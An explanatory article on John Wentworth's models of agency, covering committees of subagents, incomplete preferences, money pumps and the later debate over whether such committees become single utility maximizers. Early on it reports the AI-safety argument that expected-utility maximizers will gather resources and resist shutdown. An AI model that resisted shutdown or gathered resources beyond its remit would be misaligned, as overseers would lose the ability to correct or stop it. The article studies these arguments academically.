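# John Wentworth's models of agency: committees of subagents and utility as description length

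## Why Wentworth questioned the single utility function

Economists, decision theorists and many AI researchers model an agent as maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), has proposed two ways to revise this model. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that a system can have no utility function and still be impossible to exploit, and that such a system is better described as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every change. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), he kept the utility function but reinterpreted it, showing that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected length of the world's description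 in a chosen code. He has since withdrawn part of the first argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute convinced him that a system without a utility function does pass up something it wants.

### What a utility function demands

Where chance plays no part, a utility function is a ranking written in numbers. Give coffee 10, tea 6 and an empty cup 0, and the agent takes coffee over tea and tea over nothing; 300, 20 and 1 would do the same job. Chance makes the sizes matter. Decision theorists call a gamble over outcomes a lottery, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

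EU(X) = Σ P(o in X) · u(o)

With the first set of numbers, a sure cup of tea is worth 6 and an even chance of coffee or nothing is worth 5, so the agent keeps the tea. If the chance of coffee rises to 70 per cent, the gamble is worth 7, so the agent gives up the tea.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this kind of description. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, restates their result that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

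- Completeness: of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.
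- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, tilted far enough towards X, beats Y, and another, tilted far enough towards Z, loses to Y. No outcome is so good or so bad that its mere possibility swamps everything else.

An agent that meets the theorem's axioms has preferences that can be represented by a utility function, but it need not store any numbers. The theorem doesn't address waste or exploitation, so it gives no reason to expect a real animal, firm or machine to obey the axioms. Coherence arguments are meant to supply that reason. Roughly, the argument is that a system that does not act as if it maximized expected utility will lose something it values and get nothing in return, and that evolution, competition or training will weed such systems out.

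Philosophers mostly use these arguments to show what rationality requires of a person. Writers on AI safety, as Thornley observes, use them to predict what advanced AI systems will be like, and often go on to argue that expected-utility maximizers will gather resources and resist shutdown. A flaw in the arguments would therefore weaken the case for these predictions.

### Preferences that run in a circle

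The simplest coherence argument is that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through trades it welcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a candidate for a university post in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But the candidate prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 per swap. After trading A for C, C for B and B for A, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

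This is a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent's preferences allow every step but the agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept. No utility function fits the candidate's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

As told, though, the story depends on a candidate who never looks ahead. Someone who knew all three offers in advance would reason backwards from the last one. Anyone holding B will pay to get back to A. Moving from C to B therefore means finishing with A minus the fee, and C is better than that. The far-sighted candidate takes the first trade, refuses the second and stops at C. Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the order of the offers. Put in terms of the three contracts, the dean now announces the following:

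1. The candidate may pay $20 and keep A, which ends the matter.
2. A candidate who refuses may have B for free, which also ends the matter.
3. A candidate who refuses again may have C for free, or turn it down and keep A for free.

This time the candidate loses money by looking ahead. At the third offer, the candidate would take C over A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the candidate prefers B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A-minus-$20, so the candidate pays as long as the preference for A over B is worth more than $20. By refusing all three offers, the candidate would have kept the same contract for free. Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers in which the loss passes $1,000,000, provided that small changes in money don't alter the preferences. He grants that paying at the first step is sensible given what the candidate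 wants, and he blames the circular preferences for the loss.

Wentworth accepts the case against cycles, and in *Why Subagents?* he calls preferences consistent as long as they contain none. But he rejects the inference that an agent without cycles must have a utility function. Thornley finds that inference in what seems to be the original source of the AI-safety argument, a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who ruled out circular preferences and assumed that a complete ranking would follow. It doesn't follow, because an agent can avoid cycles and still leave some pairs of options unranked.

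### A tie and a gap

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways. It may value them equally, or it may have no ranking of them at all. Improving one option slightly distinguishes the two cases, because an agent that valued them equally will now prefer the improved option, while an agent with no ranking may still have no preference. Completeness rules out the second case. This is easy to accept because an agent offered two options has to do something, and if it reliably picks neither, it seems to value them equally.

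An agent is indifferent between two options when it values them equally, which means that a small improvement to either one decides the choice. For example, an agent that cares about money has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If one pot gains a dollar, the agent prefers that pot, and if it loses a dollar, the agent prefers the other.

Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap: the agent has no preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. An indifferent agent likes each option at least as much as the other, whereas an agent with a gap likes neither option at least as much as the other. Completeness rules out the second case, so even one gap makes an agent's preferences incomplete.

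No utility function can describe the gap. If either the egg or the album had higher utility, the agent would prefer it, and the agent prefers neither, so their utilities must be equal. But the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone, so it must have higher utility than the album too. The agent should then prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and by hypothesis it doesn't. An agent forced to choose between the egg and the album will pick one, but an arbitrary pick is not evidence of a tie, because the agent might pick just as arbitrarily after the dollar is added.

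Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. Thornley points out that, by Gustafsson's own account, the arguments for the last three assume that the agent's preferences are already complete, so they don't work without completeness.

Wentworth describes the same phenomenon in terms of trades, where an agent with no preference between two things keeps whichever one it has. He distinguishes this from indifference, under which the agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. On his reading, the egg's owner declines the album, the album's owner declines the egg, and an extra dollar changes neither decision. No trade takes place, so the dean has no loop of trades to charge for. Such an agent might still miss available gains, and Wentworth later changed his mind on this point.

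### The utility function of a market

Wentworth came to the problem from biology and finance. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalled working on two puzzles in parallel. The first was about the bacterium *E. coli*. When there is sugar in the water, the bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their mathematical models are equations for how its internal state changes over time, and nobody knows how to identify a goal or a picture of the world in those equations.

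The second puzzle was the stock market. Under the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. As Wentworth then understood the coherence theorems, a trading system that nobody can pump for money is an expected-utility maximizer. Together, these claims raised what he called an obvious question: what are the market's utility function and probabilities? An answer would have made markets much simpler to reason about.

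Wentworth eventually came across a result that economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. A representative agent would be a single imaginary trader whose preferences reproduce the behaviour of the whole market. No such trader exists in general, because the terms on which a market will trade depend on how earlier trades divided the wealth among its members. So even an ideal market, in which nobody can get free money, need not have a utility function.

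Wentworth concluded that the theorems needed repair. He told Filan that they tacitly assume a system's preferences do not depend on how it reached its present state. If that assumption is dropped, a system can be inexploitable without being a utility maximizer. He regards the ideal agent as a limiting case that real agents approach, similar to the limiting cases physicists use, and he thinks we learn what the ideal looks like by studying real agents. He therefore treats a market's failure to match the mathematics of ideal agency as evidence against the mathematics.

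The approach is reasonable, but the inference depends heavily on what "inexploitable" means. Even if outsiders cannot drain a market of money, the traders inside it may not have collected every gain available from trading with each other.

### Where the two posts belong in his research

About two years after the committee post, Wentworth proposed a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (September 2021). He cited the failed attempt to apply an existing theorem to markets as an example of how to do research: try the theorem on a real system, see what goes wrong, and fix it. He uses "selection theorem" to mean a theorem that identifies what kind of agent a selection pressure, such as natural selection, neural network training or the need to turn a profit, will tend to produce across a broad class of environments. The programme's questions are what parts such an agent has, what passes between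 those parts and the surroundings, and how the abstract description relates to the underlying physical system.

Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as early but flawed examples. They yield an agent made of a utility function and a probability distribution, but only for a system that interacts with the world through a set of bets specified in advance. The subagents argument revises the part about the utility function. Wentworth writes that when a system has internal state, its goal will be Pareto optimality over several utility functions, meaning that it will end up where no available change could raise one subagent's utility without lowering another's. He presents this as a partial answer to one narrow question about goals. It leaves open how the system represents the world and what its internal architecture looks like. The link to selection is also indirect. The argument is that any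 other strategy is dominated, meaning that the agent would prefer the result of some available alternative, and one then has to assume that selection finds that alternative.

*The Plan* (December 2021), his overview of how he hoped to solve alignment, came after both posts. Its first step is to clear up fundamental confusions about agency before trying to build an AI that learns human values. He writes that coherence theorems have "important shortcomings" and that the field still has to work out good models of what optimization means. One can read the committee post as an earlier attempt to fix the theorems, and the description-length post as an earlier attempt to model optimization. In the plan, however, he puts abstraction ahead of both, meaning the question of how a mind can summarize a complicated world in a few useful concepts, and files the coherence theorems under "cruft to clean up".

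Wentworth has since become more committed to that ordering. In comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, a reader asked whether advanced AI might not maximize expected utility. Wentworth replied that the key questions are which variables the utility is over, in what model those variables live and what measuring stick applies. He had not given up on utility functions. By *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he thought that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of a model's possible settings shapes what it learns, had the right conceptual picture for the selection-theorems side of his work. *The Plan − 2024 Update* still lists a toy coherence theorem among the year's results.

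According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth's research now centres on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, any observer of a gas ends up tracking its energy, volume and number of particles. He and Lorell consider their work on "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of information that many parts of a system carry at once, their main advance so far, and they are looking for the next one. The update mentions neither the committee of subagents nor description length.

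## How a committee with vetoes represents incomplete preferences

Wentworth's example in *Why Subagents?* is an agent that chooses among four pizzas. It likes plain cheese least and a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has. These preferences can be drawn as a graph, with arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The arrows lead from each pizza to the ones the agent prefers and would trade it for. They don't lead from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, so the preferences are incomplete. They also never lead from a pizza back to itself, so the preferences contain no cycle.

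Without cycles, one can still line up the pizzas so that every arrow points forward, then score each by its place in line: cheese 1, pepperoni 2, mushroom 3, both 4. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. It guarantees only that if the agent prefers one pizza to another, the preferred one has the higher score. Wentworth didn't know of a standard term, but economists call it a Richter-Peleg utility, after the two authors who first explored the idea, according to *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020).

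The toppings can be ranked equally well as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both or as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both. Wentworth argues that some systems have no undiscovered preference that would settle which ranking is right. They refuse to trade pepperoni for mushroom and also refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni, so either ranking gets one of those refusals wrong.

### Two rankings and a veto

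Wentworth's solution is a committee that makes a change only if every member approves. Each member approves a change unless it lowers that member's own utility. For the pizza agent, keeping both lines and giving one to each member is enough.

| Pizza | Member one | Member two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Both members gain from trading cheese for anything else or one topping for two, and they veto the reverse trades. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom raises member one's utility from 2 to 3 but lowers member two's from 3 to 2, so member two vetoes it. Member one vetoes the swap back. The committee therefore makes exactly the trades that the original agent makes.

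The preferences don't fully determine what the agent does. If it holds cheese and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, both members would approve either trade. The topping it takes then depends on something else about the agent, such as which offer it considers first.

The same method works for any finite set of options with no preference cycles. If the agent leaves two options, x and y, unranked, adding an arrow from x to y cannot create a cycle, because that would require an existing route from y to x. Some line that respects the agent's preferences therefore puts x before y, and by the same reasoning another puts y before x. A committee with two such members for every unranked pair, one for each line, will agree on the agent's preferences and on nothing else.

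### How many members it takes

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can represent them. For the four pizzas it is two, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or score them equally. If it scored them equally, it would swap them freely.

Adding a third topping gives a case where the committee needs three members. Let a1 have only pepperoni, a2 only mushroom, and a3 only olives. Let b1 have mushroom and olives, b2 pepperoni and olives, and b3 pepperoni and mushroom. The agent trades only when it gains a topping without losing one, so it prefers each b to every a except the one with the same number.

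Since the agent won't trade a1 for b1, some member must score a1 above b1. The same goes for the pairs a2, b2 and a3, b3. Suppose one member did this for the first two pairs. The agent does trade a2 for b1 and a1 for b2, so this member must also score b1 at least as high as a2, and b2 at least as high as a1. Its scores would then satisfy a1 > b1 ≥ a2 > b2 ≥ a1, which is impossible because it puts a1 above itself. The same argument applies to any two pairs, so each member can score a above b in only one pair, and the committee needs at least three members. Three are enough if one values only pepperoni, another only mushrooms and the third only olives.

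With ten toppings, there are ten pizzas with a single topping and ten that lack just one. Representing the preferences over these 20 pizzas requires a committee of ten, half as many members as options. But the same ten members could represent the preferences over all 1,024 possible pizzas. Committee size depends on how much pattern the preferences have as well as on the number of options.

Wentworth notes that infinitely many options may require infinitely many members. A committee still exists in that case. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) cites a general result by the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that any preferences can be represented by some set of utility functions if they are transitive and treat each option as at least as good as itself. One way to build the set is to have one member per option, who gives 1 to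 everything at least as good as that option and 0 to everything else. This committee merely restates the agent's preferences, whereas one much smaller than the list of options is informative.

### Preferences that depend on the past

Wentworth interprets a missing preference as a tendency to stay put mainly because he wants to model path dependence, where a system's current preferences depend on how it reached its present state. He imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If the only states are "in New York" and "in Boston", these preferences form a cycle.

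Wentworth solves this by splitting the state in two. "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia" look the same from outside but count as separate states. Boston must be split too, since a traveller there also remembers where the trip began. One arrow runs from Boston to New York among the DC states, another runs from New York to Boston among the Philadelphia states, and no arrow joins the two groups. The traveller cannot change where the trip began, so he says there can be no preference between the two versions of New York.

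Two members are enough here as well. One ranks every Philadelphia state above every DC state, the other does the opposite, and both agree on the order within each group. They disagree only about which past would have been better, which no available trade can change. The committee represents the traveller's preferences correctly, even though this disagreement doesn't correspond to any conflict in the traveller's mind.

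The members of a market are easier to recognize. Suppose Alice and Bob own p peppers and m mushrooms each, in differing amounts, and have these utilities:

Alice: ln p + ½ ln m

Bob: ½ ln p + ln m

Alice and Bob together hold 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers them one pepper in exchange for one of their mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she decides. Gaining the pepper adds about 1/100 to her utility and losing the mushroom subtracts about 1/200, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses, because the pepper adds about 1/200 to his utility and losing the mushroom subtracts about 1/100.

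The split can be less extreme. If Alice has 80 peppers and 50 mushrooms and Bob has 20 peppers and 50 mushrooms, each values one more pepper at 1.25 mushrooms, so they have no reason to trade with each other, and the market takes the outsider's offer. If Alice instead has 50 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Bob has 50 peppers and 80 mushrooms, each values a pepper at 0.8 mushrooms, and the market refuses. A utility function over the market's total holdings would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms both above and below 100 of each.

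Even at a known price, the market's final holdings depend on how wealth is divided between Alice and Bob. If the outsider will trade any amount at one for one, a market that Alice owns almost entirely ends up with about 133 peppers and 67 mushrooms, and one that Bob owns almost entirely ends up with the reverse. Past trading helps determine how wealth is divided. For instance, Bob keeps more of his wealth in mushrooms than Alice does, so a rise in the price of mushrooms shifts wealth towards him.

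The path dependence disappears once the market's state includes who owns what. Alice and Bob are the committee, and each vetoes any deal that leaves them worse off. They can often divide an outside trade in several ways, and under Wentworth's rule the market accepts the trade if at least one division hurts neither of them. The market has no preference between Alice being rich and Bob being rich, because each would veto giving wealth to the other.

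### What may count as part of the state

Wentworth splits a state only when the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there. He does not discuss in the post how much of the past one may add to a state this way. This matters because if a state includes the agent's whole history, the agent can never return to an earlier state, since its history is always longer than before, so its preferences cannot form a cycle.

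The university candidate who paid $60 to go from contract A to C to B and back to A went in a circle if the state is only the contract. If the state includes the full history, the candidate passed through four different states, and a committee of one whose utility rises at every swap describes this perfectly. It is then unclear whether the candidate wasted any money. Saying so assumes that the candidate prefers A with the money and no swaps to A without the money after three swaps. But those states have different pasts, and on Wentworth's account an agent has no preference between states when it cannot get from one to the other.

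So the result rules nothing out until someone limits what counts as part of the state. For the market, a list of each trader's holdings is a natural limit, but nobody has a comparable list for a person. The list makes the market model testable because, if tastes are fixed, two markets with the same holdings should respond to an offer in the same way, whatever their histories.

### What economists had already proved

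Doubts about completeness go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealization, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He called completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for rational people (quoted in Lederman, 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, which amounts to having a finite committee.

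The closest precedent for Wentworth's agent is in Bewley (1986), *Knightian Decision Theory*. Bewley dropped completeness and added what he called an inertia assumption, that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains, such an agent strictly prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability distribution in some set. In effect, the committee members want the same things but disagree about how likely events are. Suppose the distributions put the chance of rain anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount. At a price below $40, the agent will buy a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. It will sell one at a price above $60, and at prices from $40 to $60 it will do neither.

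Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dealt with the opposite case, where the probabilities are known and the members want different things. They showed that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o) for every u in U.

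This is Wentworth's committee with expected utilities in place of fixed scores. Besides having no cycles, the preferences must satisfy independence and a continuity condition. McCarthy and colleagues proved that a common but weaker form of continuity is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes.

Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utilities, can represent any path-dependent system that is inexploitable in some suitable sense. He called the problem wide open. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, comes nearest to it by letting both the probabilities and the utilities vary. With finitely many states and prizes, he found that dropping completeness produces a committee, but its members may value the same prize differently depending on the state of the world. Someone who turns down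 a bet on sunshine may think sunshine unlikely or may value money less on sunny days, and the mathematics cannot separate the two. Nau could guarantee only that at least one member's beliefs can be separated from its values. He had to strengthen one of the axioms to get a committee made up entirely of such members. He credits Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with an earlier theorem of this kind.

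These theorems answer perhaps half of Wentworth's question. They show that a committee can represent preferences that obey certain axioms, but not that an inexploitable system must obey those axioms. They also cover only preferences over lotteries at a single moment, whereas his systems change internally as they trade. Wentworth's premise that a system with incomplete preferences can be inexploitable is also in dispute. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) point out in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that Gustafsson's case against incomplete preferences applies to theories such as Bewley's.

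These committees also behave strangely when outcomes depend on chance. Lederman describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. This consumer would not give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. However, a coin toss between those two trades yields one extra apple and one extra orange on average. A committee with an apple lover and an orange lover would vote unanimously for the toss, even though one of them would have vetoed whichever trade results. Lederman finds this implausible and develops a theory that weakens independence to avoid it. One could also see the toss as a compromise between the two members, much like a contract. The possibility of such contracts later changed Wentworth's mind.

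### Subagents in the mind

Because human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, Wentworth hypothesizes in *Why Subagents?* that people act approximately like a committee of utility maximizers in most situations. He sees this as a theoretical basis for the familiar idea that a mind contains parts with competing wants. As a test, he imagines a future AI that scans a person's complete neural wiring and works out the preferences encoded in it. He would bet that the AI finds something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to a single one, though he expects neither picture to be complete.

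The mathematics does little to support this bet, because a committee can represent someone's choices without existing anywhere in the brain, as with the two members who disagreed only about the traveller's past. Wentworth responds with an argument from evolution. If a brain is built from subagents, most changes to it produce a different committee, which still avoids cycles, while a random change to a brain with another design is likely to introduce waste. He offers this as a conjecture, and it would need evidence from biology.

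One commenter on the post found the model intuitively right and had since noticed behaviour of their own that fitted it. Another asked whether a majority or plurality of subagents might instead decide what gets the mind's attention. A commenter replied that unanimity needn't be literal, though they admitted their argument was "a little handwavy". They argued that some subagents are strong enough to block some decisions, and that if you ignore those that are too weak or don't care, the rest look like a unanimous committee.

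Ignoring the subagents that don't care is harmless, because a member whose utility stays the same approves the change anyway. Ignoring the weak ones is a bigger concession, since the veto is what rules out cycles. Suppose three subagents rank three toppings as follows, and the majority decides:

- pepperoni, mushroom, olives
- mushroom, olives, pepperoni
- olives, pepperoni, mushroom

Two of the three subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two prefer mushroom to olives, and two prefer olives to pepperoni. If the majority decides, anyone who charges a small fee per swap can trade this mind from olives to mushroom to pepperoni and back to olives. People may well be made of subagents, but if real subagents outvote or overpower each other, the argument from inexploitability doesn't support that view.

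Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, began sketching a broader theory of composite agents in 2025 under the name "coalitional agency". He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that it applies both to an agent and to the smaller agents inside it.

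## Whether a committee turns into a single maximizer

Soares objected that the members of a capable committee would not put up with its vetoes, because the vetoes cost them things they want. He set out the objection in a dialogue that condenses a real conversation with Wentworth, who told him it didn't misrepresent his views in any important way. The committee is again a market with two members, Alice and Bob, who receive two offers:

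- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both. If it had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would be back where he started. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. The market has passed up a sure gain, though it has lost nothing it already had.

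Wentworth took this as proof that agents don't combine into a larger agent. Soares replied that real traders would accept both offers and settle up afterwards, because they want the peppers. Wentworth pointed out that they can't just do whatever raises total utility, since multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten describes the same preferences but changes the total. Soares agreed that the traders also need some shared idea of a fair split, but he thought they could cooperate even without side payments. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

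Wentworth conceded that this partly changed his mind, but he held to the narrower claim that many real systems cannot strike such bargains. The pancreas and the thalamus don't bargain over the body's energy supply, and traders in real financial markets coordinate badly. He would still bet that inexploitability describes most people better than utility maximization does. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation, but he doesn't expect very powerful AI systems to share that weakness.

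### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell turned the objection into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, published in June 2023. It quotes the opening of the 2019 post and calls it wrong. The committee now consists of John and David, who must agree on one pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
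| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up his veto if the other does the same.

To see what the vetoes cost, suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and then receives a single offer, which is anchovy with probability 1/4 and pepperoni with probability 3/4. The contract can take a milder or a stronger form:

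| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| John always gives way, David one time in three | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

If both always give way, David ends up worse off than with the vetoes, because pepperoni offers are three times as common as anchovy offers and he loses his favourite too often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. When David gives way one time in three, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both men prefer this, whatever the sizes of their utilities.

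With these utilities, both men gain as long as David gives way with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. John wants it higher and David wants it lower, so they still have to bargain over the exact value. Once they settle on 1/3, they act like a single agent whose utility is John's plus twice David's. This agent's utility is 4 for mushroom and 7 each for pepperoni and anchovy, so it never keeps mushroom when it can have either of the others.

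The general argument applies to any system that has finitely many states, prefers B to A, and has no preference between C and either of them. This is a preferential gap, where C is the album, A is the egg and B is the egg with a dollar. The system can randomly adopt a preference for C over A, which makes C more common, and a preference for B over C, which makes C rarer. With the right probabilities, the two effects on C cancel, leaving a net shift from A to B. If a system contains no such trio, its states fall into ranked groups with no preferences inside a group, and numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with no such gains left is a utility maximizer.

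Most economists say that real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell cheekily conclude that, if so, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a cut of the gains. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them.

They present all this as the core of an argument, and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. One weakness is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but then judge each offer only by the pizza in front of them. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. Otherwise the argument has to replace each pizza's utility with its value given the trades still to come, which changes as time runs out and they learn more. The contract also depends on John and David agreeing about which offers are likely. If they don't,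 there may be no probability they would both accept, although they could then bet with each other.

### An agent that plans ahead

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley had already reviewed the results that AI-safety writers cite for the claim that an agent without a utility function will pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them establishes it. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

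Thornley considers a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested as an argument against incomplete preferences. Someone with a gap between the egg and the album might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and be a dollar poorer. But the person's preferences don't require either swap. Thornley proposes avoiding such losses by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent never faces a choice where every option is worse than something it gave up.

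Wentworth's committee avoids this pump by refusing the first swap. But it also refuses the first swap when the trades run the other way, from the egg to the album and then to the egg with a dollar, so it never gets the dollar. John and David have the same problem with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the shortsighted veto and proposed the Caprice Rule instead. Under this rule, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something that all its utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

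Suppose a Caprice agent holds mushroom and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. It won't keep mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both utility functions. So it takes the anchovy, and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. Either way, it hasn't passed up a topping that is better by both utility functions, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

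A shortsighted agent would miss the gain, but Thornley points out that it wouldn't know it was missing anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. The pressure to change them would have to come from a designer or a training process. That may well happen, but it differs from the usual coherence argument, in which an advanced agent notices its own waste and corrects it. A human designer might also want to keep the gaps in the agent's preferences.

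Thornley also offered a case in which commitment seems useless. A shortsighted agent picks a small mushroom pizza or a small anchovy pizza. Only one of the two, each with equal probability, will later come with a chance to upgrade to a large pizza of the other kind. Size doesn't settle the agent's choice between mushroom and anchovy. Whichever pizza it commits to picking, it has a 50 per cent chance of missing the upgrade. But the case doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell, because a designer could also commit the agent to accepting upgrades. If the agent picks at random and always keeps its first pizza, it ends up with a small mushroom or a small anchovy, half the time each. If it picks at random and accepts every upgrade, it gets each of the four pizzas a quarter of the time, which shifts half the probability of each small pizza to a large one of the same kind.

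### What counts as a missed gain

Wentworth answered that the problem with the Caprice Rule is that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't tell whether they will later be able to swap it for pepperoni.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble. Suppose John and David hold mushroom, and a pepperoni offer will follow with probability 1/4 if they take the anchovy. Then John can expect at most 1.5 from the trade, compared with 2 from the mushroom. David gains from the trade and John loses, so the committee has no preference between the gamble and the mushroom, and in Thornley's view it may keep the mushroom.

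Another commenter disagreed, arguing that keeping the mushroom looks like a dominated strategy. Taking the anchovy leads to pepperoni a quarter of the time, which is better than mushroom, and otherwise to anchovy, which is no worse than mushroom by the committee's preferences.

The two sides were using different definitions. Thornley calls a plan dominated only if the agent prefers the gamble that some other plan leads to. The commenter compared the plans' results one by one and counted a gap as "no worse". Thornley showed that this second test produces preferences that run in a circle. By that test, all of the following hold:

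1. The album beats a coin toss between a scratched album and the egg with a dollar.
2. That toss beats the egg.
3. The egg beats a coin toss between a scratched egg and the album with a dollar.
4. That toss beats the album.

Thornley doesn't need to change the coin between steps, which the commenter suspected him of doing. Every comparison is between a coin toss and a certain outcome, so the same coin works for all of them. Thornley's definition is better for this reason.

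But John and David's contract also passes his test. It leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both of their expected utilities rise. A planner that knew the odds would reject the pair of vetoes as dominated and, under the Caprice Rule, adopt a better plan. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that has adopted such a plan still has incomplete preferences in any sense that matters.

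### Whether the gaps close over time

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved theorems about Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule much like Thornley's. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, drops any that are worse than an alternative it had earlier, and may pick any of the rest. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss, passes up a sure gain, or has to choose against its preferences.

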